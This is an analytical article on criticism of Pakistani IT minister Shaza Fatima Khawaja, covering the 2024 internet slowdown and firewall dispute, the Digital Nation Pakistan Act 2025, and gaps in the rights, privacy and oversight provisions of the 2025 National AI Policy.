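# Criticism of Pakistan's AI and digital policies under Shaza Fatima Khawaja

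## The minister, her critics and what the National AI Policy says

Shaza Fatima Khawaja is a politician who has run Pakistan's Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication (the IT ministry) since March 2024. The ministry makes policy on telecoms, government digitisation and artificial intelligence. It wrote Pakistan's first National AI Policy, which the federal cabinet approved on 30 July 2025. Digital rights groups, the software industry and newspaper commentators have criticised much of this work. The main disputes concern an internet slowdown in 2024, the Digital Nation Pakistan Act of January 2025, and the AI policy. Critics of the AI policy object to its treatment of rights and doubt that the government can deliver what it announced.

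Khawaja took her oath on 11 March 2024 as a minister of state, the junior ministerial rank, and Gulf Today (2024) noted that she was the only woman in the new cabinet. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif gave her the IT portfolio the next day, according to ProPakistani's *Shaza Fatima Khawaja Appointed As The New IT Minister* (2024). She became a federal minister on 27 February 2025, the date on the notification from the Cabinet Division (2025), and kept the same ministry, as the news site Nukta reported. Her official profile, the Ministry of IT and Telecom's *Ms. Shaza Fatima Khawaja*, uses both titles. The AI policy would also make the federal IT minister chair of a proposed AI Council. Some of what her critics dislike began before she took office, including the AI policy, whose first draft dates from May 2023, under an earlier minister.

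### The critics

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) is a women-led organisation that has worked on digital rights since 2013. It speaks for people whose expression or privacy is at risk online, and OONI's profile, *Digital Rights Foundation*, puts women, gender minorities and human rights defenders first among them. DRF analysed the draft AI policy in 2023. Its *DRF Analyses Pakistans National AI Policy 2025* (2026) builds on that work, which the group considers still relevant to the approved version.

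Bolo Bhi, Urdu for "speak up", is a not-for-profit that works on internet access, privacy, legislation and government transparency, according to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition it joined. It argues that internet users are citizens with a right to speak and to know. Its co-founder Farieha Aziz led the 2015 campaign to stop Pakistan's cybercrime law, according to CPDP's *Farieha Aziz*. Its director, Usama Khilji, is also a newspaper columnist, and Dawn's *Stories by Usama Khilji* lists pieces from 2026 on firewalls, press freedom and AI in war. When Bolo Bhi and a Dawn opinion piece agree, both may therefore reflect Khilji's views.

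P@SHA, the Pakistan Software Houses Association, is the main industry body for IT companies and represents their commercial interests. Shoaib A. Khan of P@SHA was on the committee that drafted the AI policy, so the association helped write the policy and also has a stake in what the ministry does with it.

Dawn and The News, both general English-language dailies, and Business Recorder, a financial daily, are the most important newspapers here. Unlike editorials, which state the newspaper's position, opinion articles give only the views of their writers, who often have a professional interest in the subject. For example, a data privacy lawyer wrote Dawn's *Collecting dust* (2024), an early complaint about the AI policy's slow progress.

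### Two laws behind the disputes

Two pieces of legislation come up again and again in these arguments, and only one of them is in force.

The Personal Data Protection Bill, in preparation since 2018, would ban sharing a person's data with companies or government bodies without permission. It would also create a regulator, the National Commission for Personal Data Protection, to act as a civil court for complaints. The cabinet approved a version in 2023, according to The Express Tribune, but the bill was still not law in August 2026, when Khan (2026), in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law*, blamed a lack of political will.

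The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (Peca) is Pakistan's cybercrime law. Pakistan has no privacy law, and *Data Protection in Pakistan*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, treats Peca as a substitute because it sets penalties for misuse of personal information. An amendment in early 2025 made it a crime to spread "false or fake" information, and Khilji has since asked in Dawn who decides what is false and whether jail is a proportionate penalty.

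### From the 2023 draft to the approved policy

The Ministry of IT and Telecom published its first *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* in May 2023. According to the Press Information Department's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Need of Hour* (2023), Syed Amin Ul Haque, then the minister, invited comments until 15 June, so the public had about three weeks to respond. The draft already contained much of the final policy's design. It had four pillars and fifteen numbered targets, including a dedicated AI fund, a network of research centres, an AI regulator and one million people trained by 2027.

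Then very little happened in public. In February 2024, the lawyer writing in Dawn pointed out that the ministry had missed its own December 2023 deadline for a final version. In October 2024, seven months into Khawaja's tenure, ProPakistani's *IT Ministry's National AI Policy Still in Draft Phase With Zero Progress* (2024) reported that a committee from industry, academia, civil society and government had yet to complete the consultation. Aneel Salman of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute chaired that committee. On 23 July 2025, Khawaja told a university seminar that the policy was final after a year of consultations at home and abroad, according to APP, the state news agency. The cabinet approved it a week later.

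The Ministry of IT and Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) is a plan of about 25 pages, not a law. Any audits or penalties it calls for will not be binding until parliament or a regulator acts.

The policy has six pillars: an AI innovation ecosystem, awareness and readiness, a secure AI ecosystem, transformation and evolution, AI infrastructure, and international partnerships. The names are loose and the contents overlap. The innovation pillar is mostly about money and research centres. The awareness pillar is about training and has most of the annual numbers: 200,000 people trained, 20,000 internships with a stipend, 3,000 postgraduate scholarships, and interest-free loans for 15,000 students. Nearly all the safeguards are in the security pillar, which calls for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, a public register of the AI systems that government bodies run,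 impact assessments for high-impact systems, and a framework for outside auditors. The transformation pillar calls for roadmaps to bring AI into priority areas that include schools, healthcare, farming, land records and policing, starting in 2025–26. The infrastructure pillar covers a national grid of computing centres and shared datasets, and the partnerships pillar covers joint research and agreements with foreign governments.

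### Who would pay for it and who would run it

The policy requires at least 30 per cent of the research and development fund of Ignite, the state technology fund under the IT ministry, to go permanently into a National AI Fund. A committee formed within two months of the policy's enactment is to oversee the spending. The 2023 draft set the same percentage but proposed an autonomous organisation with its own board, a chief executive hired from industry, and an annual audit open to the public. The approved text replaces that organisation with the committee and does not mention a published audit.

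The National AI Fund would finance the Centres of Excellence in AI, with main centres in Islamabad, Karachi and Lahore and auxiliary ones in Peshawar, Quetta, Faisalabad and Hyderabad. Under the policy, the centres are to do research, give universities and start-ups access to computing power, run scholarships and internships, help write school curricula, train civil servants, and help regulators set up "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can test new products before ordinary rules apply in full.

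The AI Council sits at the top and is to set direction, review progress and guide the fund's spending. The IT minister would chair it. The other members would be the senior civil servants of three ministries, the chief secretaries of the provinces, the heads of the Higher Education Commission and the Pakistan Digital Authority, representatives of sectors such as health and farming, and one expert each from academia, industry, civil society and citizen advocacy groups. A Policy Implementation Cell inside the IT ministry would handle the daily work. Khawaja's ministry wrote the policy and would carry it out, and its minister would chair the council that reviews the ministry's progress.

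The policy makes the AI Directorate responsible for regulation. The directorate would issue guidelines on disinformation, fake news and data privacy breaches in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), and act against copyright infringement by these tools. It would sit under the National Commission for Personal Data Protection, which will not exist until parliament passes the data protection bill. The ministry kept this arrangement from the 2023 draft, although the lawyer in Dawn had said it put the cart before the horse.

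An action matrix at the end of the document turns all this into 26 targets, each with a deadline and a responsible body. The cabinet approved the policy in mid-2025, and the deadlines are short, with three targets due in 2025, nineteen in 2026 and four in 2027. The Centres of Excellence lead or share the lead on eleven targets, including their own establishment. The data protection commission leads on two, including the creation of the AI Directorate.

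On the day of the approval, the government announced a shorter list of targets in rounder numbers: one million AI professionals trained by 2030, 3,000 scholarships a year, and, within five years, 50,000 AI-driven civic projects and 1,000 local AI products. ProPakistani's *Pakistan Finally Has an AI Policy, Targets One Million AI Professionals* reported these targets. They are the figures most Pakistanis will have seen, and they do not all match the action matrix.

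### Khawaja's case for the policy

Khawaja described the National AI Policy as "a national commitment to responsible innovation, ethical governance, and inclusive prosperity" in the Ministry of IT and Telecom's announcement, *The Federal Cabinet has officially approved the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2025*. In a televised message, she called it revolutionary and said it aimed to place Pakistan among the developed nations, according to The Express Tribune's *AI policy to bring Pakistan among developed nations* (2025).

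Her fullest argument is in APP's *National AI policy milestone in Pakistan's digital transformation*, a report of her press briefing on 31 July 2025. She said that young Pakistanis already use tools like ChatGPT, and that foreign models may leave out Pakistan's point of view. In her view, a country that does not put its own language, religion and culture into AI systems risks losing its place in them, so Pakistan should build its own large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) and the data centres to run it. She also cited funds for start-ups led by young people, AI education for professionals and schoolchildren, and projects to bring services and training to remote areas so that nobody is "left behind".

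The worry about foreign models has support outside the government. *Pakistan's AI checklist* (Baig, 2026), an opinion article in Dawn by the founder of Media Matters for Democracy, also argues that Pakistan cannot rely entirely on them if it wants to embed AI in governance.

Khawaja said less about safety. She said the policy would protect citizens' data from cyber threats and shield children, women and marginalised communities from harmful online content. She does not name the state's own use of data or AI as a danger in any of these launch accounts. Critics such as Khilji start with that danger. In Dawn in March 2026, he complained about the misuse of firewalls for unlawful surveillance and censorship of Pakistan's own citizens.

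She also told reporters that the policy was ready to go into action and that its success depended on "clear planning and strong implementation", which is a fair standard for judging the ministry.

### Dates, 2024 to 2026

- March 2024: Khawaja takes office as minister of state and receives the IT portfolio.
- Mid-2024: Internet users across Pakistan report a slowdown, and critics blame the firewall, the state's upgraded system for filtering and managing traffic.
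- January 2025: The Digital Nation Pakistan Act becomes law. In the same month the IT ministry calls it "too early" to regulate AI, as Business Recorder (2025) reports.
- Early 2025: Parliament amends Peca.
- 27 February 2025: Khawaja becomes federal minister.
- March 2025: The ministry asks a Senate committee for 14 more days to finish the data protection bill, according to ARY News' *Approval of 'Personal Data Protection Bill' further delayed* (2025).
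- 30 July 2025: The cabinet approves the National AI Policy.
- July 2026: A Senate committee tells the cybercrime agency not to use Peca against newspapers, as Bilal (2026), in *Senators Block PECA Act to Be Used Against Newspapers*, reports.
- August 2026: The government withdraws a telecom bill from the Senate and plans a new one, according to The Express Tribune's *Senate* (2026). The data protection bill is still waiting.
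- November 2026: Khawaja cites a government commitment of $1 billion to AI and says that one million young people will receive AI training, as The Express Tribune's *AI must not deepen inequality* (2026) reports. She describes a National Data Governance Policy as still in development, although Digital Pakistan has written of it as already introduced.
- 1 December 2026: Khawaja tells a Senate committee that the firewall and the web management system are protecting the country's digital networks, according to Daily Imroz's *IT minister briefs Senate panel on cyber safeguards and connectivity* (2026).

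## The 2024 internet slowdown and the Digital Nation Pakistan Act

Pakistan's internet slowed in July 2024, four months after Khawaja took over the IT ministry. People struggled to send photos and voice notes on WhatsApp, and pages loaded slowly even on broadband. WISPAP, an association of internet providers, said networks were up to 40 per cent slower, according to Profit's *IT minister blames VPNs as actual cause of internet slowdown*.

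Many Pakistanis already suspected the state of interfering with the internet. The government had blocked X, formerly Twitter, since the February election, and people usually reached the site through virtual private networks (VPNs), as the Internet Society's *Pakistan's Open, Globally-Connected Internet is Under Threat* describes. In June, local media reported that the government was considering a firewall with deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination.

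### The $300 million estimate

In mid-August, P@SHA condemned a "hastily implemented national firewall" and demanded an immediate halt to what it called a digital siege. It put the industry's losses at $300 million, warned of a mass exodus of IT companies, and asked for a joint committee of industry and government to plan any further changes. The statement did not include a calculation or time period for the losses.

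Ali Ihsan, the association's senior vice chairman, told Geo News on 19 August that the figure rested on complaints from businesses and on damage to the industry's reputation, according to The News' *P@SHA laments being kept 'out of loop' on internet slowdown issue*. He said leading IT companies had told him that 40 per cent of their outsourcing services were affected. He also said that a healthcare company had lost 200 phone lines for a week and that his own call about a $500,000 contract had dropped for an hour and a half.

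These are real losses, but they don't add up to $300 million, and most of the total must come from contracts that clients might withhold in future. P@SHA's estimate equals about a month of Pakistan's IT exports, which were worth $298 million in June 2024 and $3.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended that month, according to Profit's *Internet firewall could cost Pakistan's economy $300 million*. The only official figure from that August is far smaller, but it leaves out the IT industry. The head of the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the telecom regulator, put the telecom sector's loss at 300 million rupees, or about $1 million.

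Exports kept growing, by 18.5 per cent to $3.8 billion in 2024–25, which makes the predicted exodus look overstated. Hamza reports in *Confusion in Pakistan parliament over control of web monitoring, firewall systems* that Khawaja cited this growth in a written reply to parliament in April 2026, but gave no specific assessment of what the slowdowns had cost. The slowdowns may still have caused losses, since exports had risen by 24 per cent the year before and might have grown faster without the disruption.

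Ihsan's other complaint is harder to dismiss. He said that some filtering had been in place for ten years without trouble because the regulator had kept the industry informed, but that this time the government had left P@SHA "out of the loop". If it had asked, P@SHA would have advised it to exempt registered IT businesses from the firewall. Khawaja said that she was in touch with internet providers and telecom companies, but that does not address the software houses' complaint.

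### Khawaja's VPN explanation

Khawaja gave her main reply at a press conference on 18 August, where she said the government had neither shut down nor slowed the internet and called reports to the contrary "completely false". According to Business Recorder's *IT minister denies reports govt throttling internet speed*, she said that a few apps had trouble downloading content, that a large part of the population turned to VPNs, and that the VPNs strained the network. She also blamed a faulty cable. According to Profit, she avoided questions about a firewall but confirmed that the government was upgrading its "web management system" against cyber threats. ABC News' *Pakistan suffers internet slowdown as government denies setting up a national firewall* reported that she also said the authorities were "tirelessly trying" to find the root of the problem, although she had already blamed VPNs and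 the cable.

A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another server, usually in another country, so the local provider can't see which site the user is visiting. Popular services keep copies of their videos and images on servers close to their users, known as content delivery networks (CDNs). A VPN user's request seems to come from abroad, so the file comes from abroad too, over undersea cables. If enough people use VPNs at once, the cables fill up and everyone's connection slows down.

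But a VPN can also make a connection faster. If equipment inside the country is delaying or blocking certain kinds of traffic, encryption makes that traffic harder to recognise, so it may pass through unaffected. Khawaja's explanation is therefore possible in principle, and it can be tested.

### How well the explanation holds up

In Dawn's *Digital check-post* (2024), Farieha Aziz of Bolo Bhi wrote that Khawaja had failed to say why people needed VPNs in the first place, which was mainly that WhatsApp would not send or download media. She argued that a broken cable or a crowded network would not disrupt just one function of one app. By Khawaja's own account, the apps failed before people switched to VPNs, so VPNs can at most have made an existing problem worse.

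Bytes for All, a Pakistani digital rights group, then ran the obvious test. In August 2024 it measured speeds on the four internet providers with the most users, with and without a VPN, using two open-source tools called NDT and MSAK. Dawn published the download speeds, in megabits per second:

| Connection | Tool | Without VPN | With VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadband | NDT | 20.42 | 56.95 |
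| Fixed broadband | MSAK | 0.48 | 27.31 |
| Mobile broadband | NDT | 1.94 | 8.98 |
| Mobile broadband | MSAK | 0.33 | 10.24 |

The VPN was faster every time, and fewer data packets were lost and resent. Bytes for All concluded that the providers were manipulating traffic or that deep packet inspection was in use. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the two tools gave 20.42 and 0.48 for the same kind of connection. The group also treated a delay of about 200 milliseconds on fixed lines as a possible sign of inspection, though a distant test server could cause the same delay. But the VPN's consistently better results are a serious problem for Khawaja. If VPN traffic had filled the international cables, VPN users should have suffered at least as much as everyone else. She did not respond to Dawn's request for comment.

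The best evidence on her side came from the PTA in January 2025. After an investigation, it blamed inadequate cable capacity and heavy VPN use, and said that CDNs normally deliver 70 per cent of Pakistan's internet service. VPN traffic peaked at 634 gigabits per second in August 2024 and 815 in October, then settled at 437 in late December, a level officials called normal, according to Nukta's *Pakistan internet woes linked to VPN usage and cable capacity*. The PTA put total undersea capacity at 9,500 gigabits per second, so the August peak used less than 7 per cent of capacity, and the excess over the normal level was about 2 per cent. That excess could slow service at busy hours with a cable out, but it is small for an explanation of a national slowdown. *Internet slowdowns linked to VPN* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reported that the PTA also placed the VPN surge during the disruptions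 and said it slowed services further. This order of events matches Aziz's account.

The regulator had been less sure in August, when it gave the Lahore High Court four causes for the slowdown: a damaged undersea cable, an internet company's mistake on 31 July, a cyberattack on 15 August, and VPNs.

### The regulator and the firewall

PTA chairman Hafeezur Rehman, a retired major general, appeared before a National Assembly committee on 21 August 2024, and two newspapers gave conflicting accounts of what he said. *PTA admits setting up firewall to manage social media* (Bhutta, 2024) reported that Rehman acknowledged the state had installed a national firewall under a decision of the previous government. Dawn reported that he dismissed claims about a firewall and said the government was only upgrading its web management system. In February 2026, Rehman told the same committee that "firewall"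 was a colloquial name for the web monitoring system (Dawn, 2026), which means both newspapers had described the same equipment.

The regulator admitted that the firewall exists, but has never admitted that it slowed the internet. In August 2024, officials argued that the firewall could not be responsible because it was not yet fully deployed. Rehman weakened that defence in 2026 when he told the committee that the latest upgrade took place in 2023, before the slowdown, although in August 2024 he had described an upgrade still in progress.

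Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), which announces a year-long investigation with several media and technical partners, also dates the new system to 2023. The investigators used trade databases and a leak from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. They found that Geedge's technology had replaced a system from the Canadian company Sandvine, and that the new version, WMS 2.0, can block VPNs and individual websites. According to *Shadows of control*, Amnesty's slide presentation of the findings, the equipment sits at cable landing stations or international exchanges, where Pakistan's traffic enters and leaves the country. Equipment there could slow the internet across the whole country if it were overloaded or badly configured, but Amnesty does not show that this happened in the summer of 2024. The Pakistani government answered none of Amnesty's letters.

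The firewall remains the most likely cause because it would explain both the WhatsApp faults and the faster speeds over VPNs, but nobody outside the state and its suppliers has the records that would prove it. Khawaja's claim that VPNs were to blame is weak. Her narrower claim, that the government did not slow the internet on purpose to silence opponents, could still be true, since a botched installation of the firewall would have had the same effect.

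Her later statements have not cleared this up. In her April 2026 reply, Khawaja told parliament that private telecom operators pay for the monitoring system, that it involves no public money, and that the PTA "is not involved in the procurement". She said the system blocks illegal international calls and content prohibited under Peca, without censorship that would compromise free expression or privacy. Minutes later, her parliamentary secretary told the house that the PTA actively monitors the system and can block websites. Amnesty says the system was publicly funded. A month before Khawaja's reply, Usama Khilji of Bolo Bhi had asked the ministry and the PTA, in Dawn's *Firewall confusion* (2026), to publish the contracts, which would settle who paid. Her reply included neither the contracts nor the vendors' names.

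### What the Digital Nation Pakistan Act provides

Khawaja tabled the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill on 16 December 2024, while Pakistanis were still complaining about slow internet connections. It became law on 29 January 2025. The *Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) mostly sets out who may give orders to whom as the government moves its services online.

The National Digital Commission is the political body, chaired by the prime minister. Its other members are the four provincial chief ministers, seven federal ministers (including the IT minister), and the heads of bodies such as the tax authority, the telecom regulator and the central bank. It approves a National Digital Masterplan and can direct government entities to follow it. It has to meet only once every six months.

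The Pakistan Digital Authority, which does the daily work, has a chairperson and two other members, whom the prime minister appoints for five years and can remove "for reasons to be recorded". The authority writes the masterplan, issues regulations and standards to carry it out, and enforces a National Data Strategy across the public and private sectors. The commission can also assign it oversight of artificial intelligence. Under section 19, the authority may ask "any person" for information that it considers relevant to its smooth functioning. If an agency or entity keeps delaying, the commission can order it to comply within ten working days.

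An Oversight Committee reviews the authority's performance, and the IT minister convenes it.

The Act covers digital identity only briefly, defining it as a secure, verifiable credential that gives a person access to digital services. The National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) would issue and manage the credentials. Press reports and critics described an identity that would hold data on a citizen's health, property and other assets. The Act does not list these types of data, but it does not rule them out.

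The "data exchange layer" is a system for sharing and integrating data among government bodies. Such a system lets one office look up a record held by another without keeping a copy of the whole database. Private companies also get secure interfaces to public services and data "as required", and the Act protects them from having to share proprietary data in return. Citizens get no equally specific protection. The definition mentions privacy in only one word, and the Act has no rules on consent, how long officials may keep data, or using it for a new purpose.

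Section 28 makes the Act override other laws, except those that protect citizens' data rights or cybersecurity, which prevail over it. This exception would be a strong safeguard if the Personal Data Protection Bill were in force.

Under Section 29, nobody may challenge a decision made under the Act in any court or tribunal, except as the Act provides, and no court may issue an injunction against one. Section 23 protects officials from lawsuits over anything they do in good faith. To overcome this protection, a citizen must prove bad faith, wilful misconduct, fraud or gross negligence "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard normally used in criminal trials.

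### Objections to the bill and Khawaja's replies

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) set out the longest list of objections in *Digital Nation Pakistan Bill 2024*. It said that civil society had no chance to comment during drafting, that the new authority would duplicate existing technology boards, and that a data protection law should come first. It added that more than half the population has no reliable internet, so a digital identity could cut them off from the services it is meant to provide. DRF also objected that a minister would chair a supposedly independent oversight body, and that section 29 "shuts the door for accountability". These objections are either supported by the bill's text or fair concerns about it, except for DRF's warning that section 28 would threaten existing and future privacy laws. The bill as introduced already contained an exception for data rights.

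*Digital nation*, an editorial in The News, mocked the idea of a digital nation where WhatsApp attachments might not arrive, and asked whether the government was putting centralised data collection ahead of basic infrastructure. It did not oppose digital reform in principle, but wanted public consultation and a privacy law first, and told the government to build trust, "not firewalls". A Dawn editorial pointed to repeated data breaches at NADRA, the body that would run the new identities.

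In parliament, the opposition came mainly from Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of jailed former prime minister Imran Khan. Omar Ayub and Sher Ali Arbab wanted more time to consult experts and raised concerns about transparency and citizens' digital security. Members of the Pakistan Peoples Party, a government ally, complained that they had not received adequate documents before the meeting, but were persuaded after Khawaja answered their questions, according to Dawn.

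At that meeting, on 18 December 2024, Khawaja said that without digitisation Pakistan would "go back to the stone age", and that a two-day delay in the committee could become a two-month delay in parliament. She said China had needed 15 years to digitise its economy and India 24. These are reasons to start soon, but they don't explain why the bill had to bar the courts. The committee deferred the bill despite her warning.

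She also said that people should not view the bill only in terms of surveillance and politics. She told members that, by that logic, Pakistanis would have to turn off their televisions, phones and cars. The comparison misses the point, because DRF wanted limits on who may see the data, including a requirement that police get a judge's warrant before using it, and was not asking Pakistan to stay offline.

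Khawaja's third reply was that the ministry had consulted stakeholders extensively. DRF says civil society organisations had no say in the drafting. Both can be true if the ministry consulted government departments and industry, but then the consultation she called extensive left out the people most likely to object.

The committee amended the bill, and the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Report of the Standing Committee on the Digital Nation Pakistan Bill, 2024* prints the versions from before and after the committee's four meetings. Members removed the IT minister's post as vice chairman of the commission and required the authority's leaders to have a degree and ten years' experience. They replaced a renewable four-year term with a single five-year term. They also removed "Strategic" from the Oversight Committee's name but left the minister in charge of that committee. The committee left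 the court bar and the override clause unchanged. Neither Dawn nor Hussain's *Pakistan pushes forward with Digital Nation bill despite opposition from Khan's party* reports a response from Khawaja on the court bar.

### Does the Act centralise data?

Hussain reports Khawaja's most specific defence, that the bill would digitise institutions "without centralizing data". The Act supports her on storage, since it creates no central database and section 8(h) requires the authority to ensure that each "data custodian", such as a tax office or a land registry, keeps control of its own datasets. That clause was in the bill from the start, so DRF and The News were wrong to treat a central store of data as part of the plan. DRF's recommendation to keep data in separate places is close to what the Act provides.

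Keeping the databases separate protects people less than it sounds. Once each citizen has one digital identity that works across all of them, an official with enough access can put together a full picture of a person even though the records stay where they are. How easily depends on who may make which requests and whether anyone keeps a record of them, and the Act leaves those rules to the authority. Section 19 also lets the authority demand information. This power may cover only administrative matters, but the wording is loose and section 29 makes it hard to ask a court to decide. Khawaja was right that the data would stay where it is, but control over how it moves is centralised, which was the more important part of her critics' concern.

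### Amnesty's letter

Amnesty International (2025) wrote to Khawaja on 7 February 2025, nine days after the Act became law, and published the letter in April. It asked her to reopen the Act for amendment after a public consultation. It wanted sections 23 and 29 revoked and standard data protection principles added, including limits on what data officials collect, what they use it for and how long they keep it. It also asked for human rights assessments before any digital identity system starts, and for a guarantee that people can still get essential services without going online.

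Granting the last request would have largely addressed DRF's worry about people without internet, without slowing the government's plans much. The same letter criticised a separate draft AI bill for not requiring anyone to assess harm to people's rights. There is no public record of a reply from Khawaja.

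## Rights, privacy and consultation in the National AI Policy

The National AI Policy came six months after the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, and some of the same groups objected to it. In August 2025, the Digital Rights Foundation analysed the policy clause by clause in *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025). Usama Khilji of Bolo Bhi followed on 4 September with a shorter article in Dawn, *Governing AI* (2025). Both welcomed the policy as a step forward, but complained that it would have the state gather more data and use AI in more of its work before Pakistan has a data protection law.

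### Threat detection and "fake news"

Clause 3.1 of the Ministry of IT and Telecom's policy calls for AI systems that "monitor and respond to security breaches in real-time". DRF warns that such systems could enable mass surveillance unless a law limits them and an independent body oversees them. The clause comes under the heading of cybersecurity and, read literally, describes the kind of software banks routinely use to watch their networks for intruders. But it doesn't specify whose networks the software would watch. It would mostly monitor staff and attackers if installed on a ministry's own servers, but everyone if installed on the cables that carry the country's traffic. Khawaja already defends the firewall as a security measure, so DRF has good reason to want the limits written into law.

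DRF also complains that clause 3.1 names no existing institution or law as its basis. In *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all*, Aneel Salman (2025), the chair of the drafting committee, writes that the AI policy is tightly integrated with the National Cyber Security Policy, among others, but the published text never mentions the cyber security policy.

Clause 3.7 assigns the AI Directorate to write guidelines on disinformation and "fake news". The policy defines neither term, and DRF and Khilji fear that officials could use them against legitimate speech. Khilji adds that the policy ignores both Peca, which already deals with false information, and the social media regulator proposed in Peca's 2025 amendment, whose work the directorate might duplicate. The policy's text does not mention Peca.

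Clause 3.7 covers only generative AI, and guidelines alone cannot lead to imprisonment, but police and prosecutors could use a broad official definition of fake news in Peca cases. Khilji wants parliament to debate any such step first. DRF also worries that the policy's aim of preserving "cultural identity" could lead to censorship. This is more speculative, since no clause requires anyone to remove content on that ground.

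### Central datasets and linked records

Unlike the Digital Nation Pakistan Act, the policy plans to centralise data. Clause 5.2 would bring together datasets for training AI and set up a National and Provincial AI Data Repository. DRF objects that the clause has no rules on who owns the data, who may see it, whether people must consent, or how officials would anonymise it. The text supports this objection.

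Much of the data could be harmless, such as crop yields or Urdu text, but the policy also calls for digitising medical and land records. DRF warns that insurers could exploit medical data collected without informed consent.

DRF's analysis doesn't mention a target in the action matrix that should worry it more than clause 5.2. The target is to make Pakistani data available by 2026 for training 100 commercial AI models a year on public cloud services. The National Commission for Personal Data Protection is responsible for this target, so the future privacy regulator would also be in charge of supplying data to companies.

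The policy's most sweeping sentence about data is in a list of performance indicators for the security pillar near the end, and neither DRF nor Khilji cites it. It calls for a mechanism to "digitize and synch all existing systems" so that the state can share and gather data in real time. The systems include those of the tax board, the health sector, schools, the water and power authority, and the identity authority NADRA. An indicator doesn't require anyone to act, and the Digital Nation Pakistan Act would still leave each office in control of its own records. But the sentence describes the combined profile of a citizen that critics of that Act feared, and it sets no limits on who may see it.

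Khilji bases his surveillance argument on "E-khidmat centres", which he says the policy plans to use to offer public services through chatbots and centralised delivery. The published policy includes no plans for such centres. The indicator would have been better evidence for his argument.

### Water and power for data centres

Both critics want environmental impact assessments for data centres. Khilji writes that a large AI data centre can need up to 5 million gallons of water a day, in a country where over 80 per cent of people face water scarcity. DRF also raises concerns about carbon emissions and electronic waste. It notes that the draft data protection bill would require companies to keep some data inside Pakistan, which would increase demand for data centres there.

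Khilji slightly overstates the problem when he says that the policy "completely ignores" the climate risks of data centres. Under Clause 1.2, the computing facilities at the Centres of Excellence should be in line with environmental protection. But the policy sets no water or energy limits and requires no assessment. It also gives no sizes for the planned centres, so nobody can tell whether they would use close to 5 million gallons of water.

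Electricity may be the more immediate problem. In comments on a later data policy, the Digital Rights Foundation (2026) argued that power cuts and regular grid failures make it impractical to keep all sensitive government data in the country. Even so, the prime minister pushed for a single national data centre in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM pushes unified national data center* (2026).

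### Policing and the missing risk tiers

The fourth pillar lists policing among the priority areas for AI, alongside access to justice and faster decisions in ministries. DRF says the pillar has no mandatory human rights assessments, no complaints procedure, and no rule on who is responsible when a system causes harm. DRF wants an outright ban on processing people's faces or personal data without consent for surveillance and profiling.

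Police in Pakistan already use AI. *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan*, a later study for DRF by Shmyla Khan (2025), describes a face-matching system in Punjab that draws on more than 18 million records, including driving licences and prison files. Police in Lahore have adopted software that predicts where crime will happen, and Karachi police reported their first arrest through facial recognition in October 2025. Khan says the authorities have published no risk assessment for any of these projects. Khawaja's ministry doesn't run them, and the Punjab system dates from 2023, but the ministry did write the national policy, which encourages AI in policing and sets no specific conditions for it.

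DRF mainly proposes sorting AI systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. That law bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Makers of high-risk systems, including those that help judges interpret the law, must prove that the systems meet strict requirements before anyone uses them. For lower-risk systems such as chatbots, the law mostly requires openness.

Pakistan's policy does not sort AI systems by risk. It requires human oversight in "high-risk scenarios" and impact assessments for "high-impact AI systems, like advanced models", but defines neither term. The example is poor because it suggests that a system's impact depends on its technical power. A fairly simple face-matching program could get the wrong person jailed and still escape assessment because it is not an advanced model.

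DRF has been inconsistent about the remedy. In August 2025 it recommended a national AI law modelled on the EU's. By January 2026 its founder, Nighat Dad, was warning Pakistan not to "copy-paste Global North regulations", as The News' *Pakistan's AI policy lacks enforceable safeguards to protect rights* (2026) reports. Pakistan could borrow the EU's risk tiers and write its own list of dangerous uses, but DRF's first analysis doesn't propose a list based on Pakistani cases.

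### What clause 3.2 promises

The critics sometimes understate what the policy contains. Besides the public register, impact assessments and outside auditors, clause 3.2 promises penalties for breaking the rules and redress when a system goes wrong.

DRF acknowledges most of this when it discusses the clause, but overlooks it elsewhere. It says the policy makes no explicit commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, then admits a few pages later that the policy cites it. The policy names the recommendation in its objectives. Khilji is strictly correct that the policy has no provisions on human rights risk assessments, because clause 3.2 mentions impact assessments without saying which impacts they should cover.

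The best objection is that nothing makes these safeguards binding. DRF argues that audits, redress and a right to an explanation need a law behind them, and it could have drawn more support from the policy's action matrix. None of the matrix's 26 targets covers the register, the impact assessments, the audits or redress, so these safeguards have no deadline and no responsible body, while a campaign to make 200 people a year aware of industrial AI has both.

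The lack of a privacy law only partly explains this. Penalties require legislation, but ministries need no new law to publish a list of the AI systems they use.

In *Digital Governance and the Social Contract*, Shmyla Khan correctly notes that the policy mentions human rights only twice and never mentions the Constitution. Word counts prove little about a policy, but the omission of the Constitution matters because Article 14 protects privacy, and the Supreme Court extended that protection to communications in a case brought by Benazir Bhutto. Pakistanis already have some legal protection, and the policy could have directed officials to respect it.

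### A regulator that depends on an unpassed law

The AI Directorate cannot start work as planned until several other things happen, in this order:

1. Parliament passes the Personal Data Protection Bill.
2. The government sets up the National Commission for Personal Data Protection under that law.
3. The commission creates the AI Directorate, which the action matrix expects by 2026.
4. The directorate writes guidelines on generative AI and helps ministries and companies adopt AI within the rules.

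Pakistan is still at the first step, and the commission that is due to create the regulator by the end of 2026 does not exist yet. The regulator must therefore wait for the bill. The national data repository has the same deadline, but the government can build it without waiting because it is the job of the National IT Board, which already exists.

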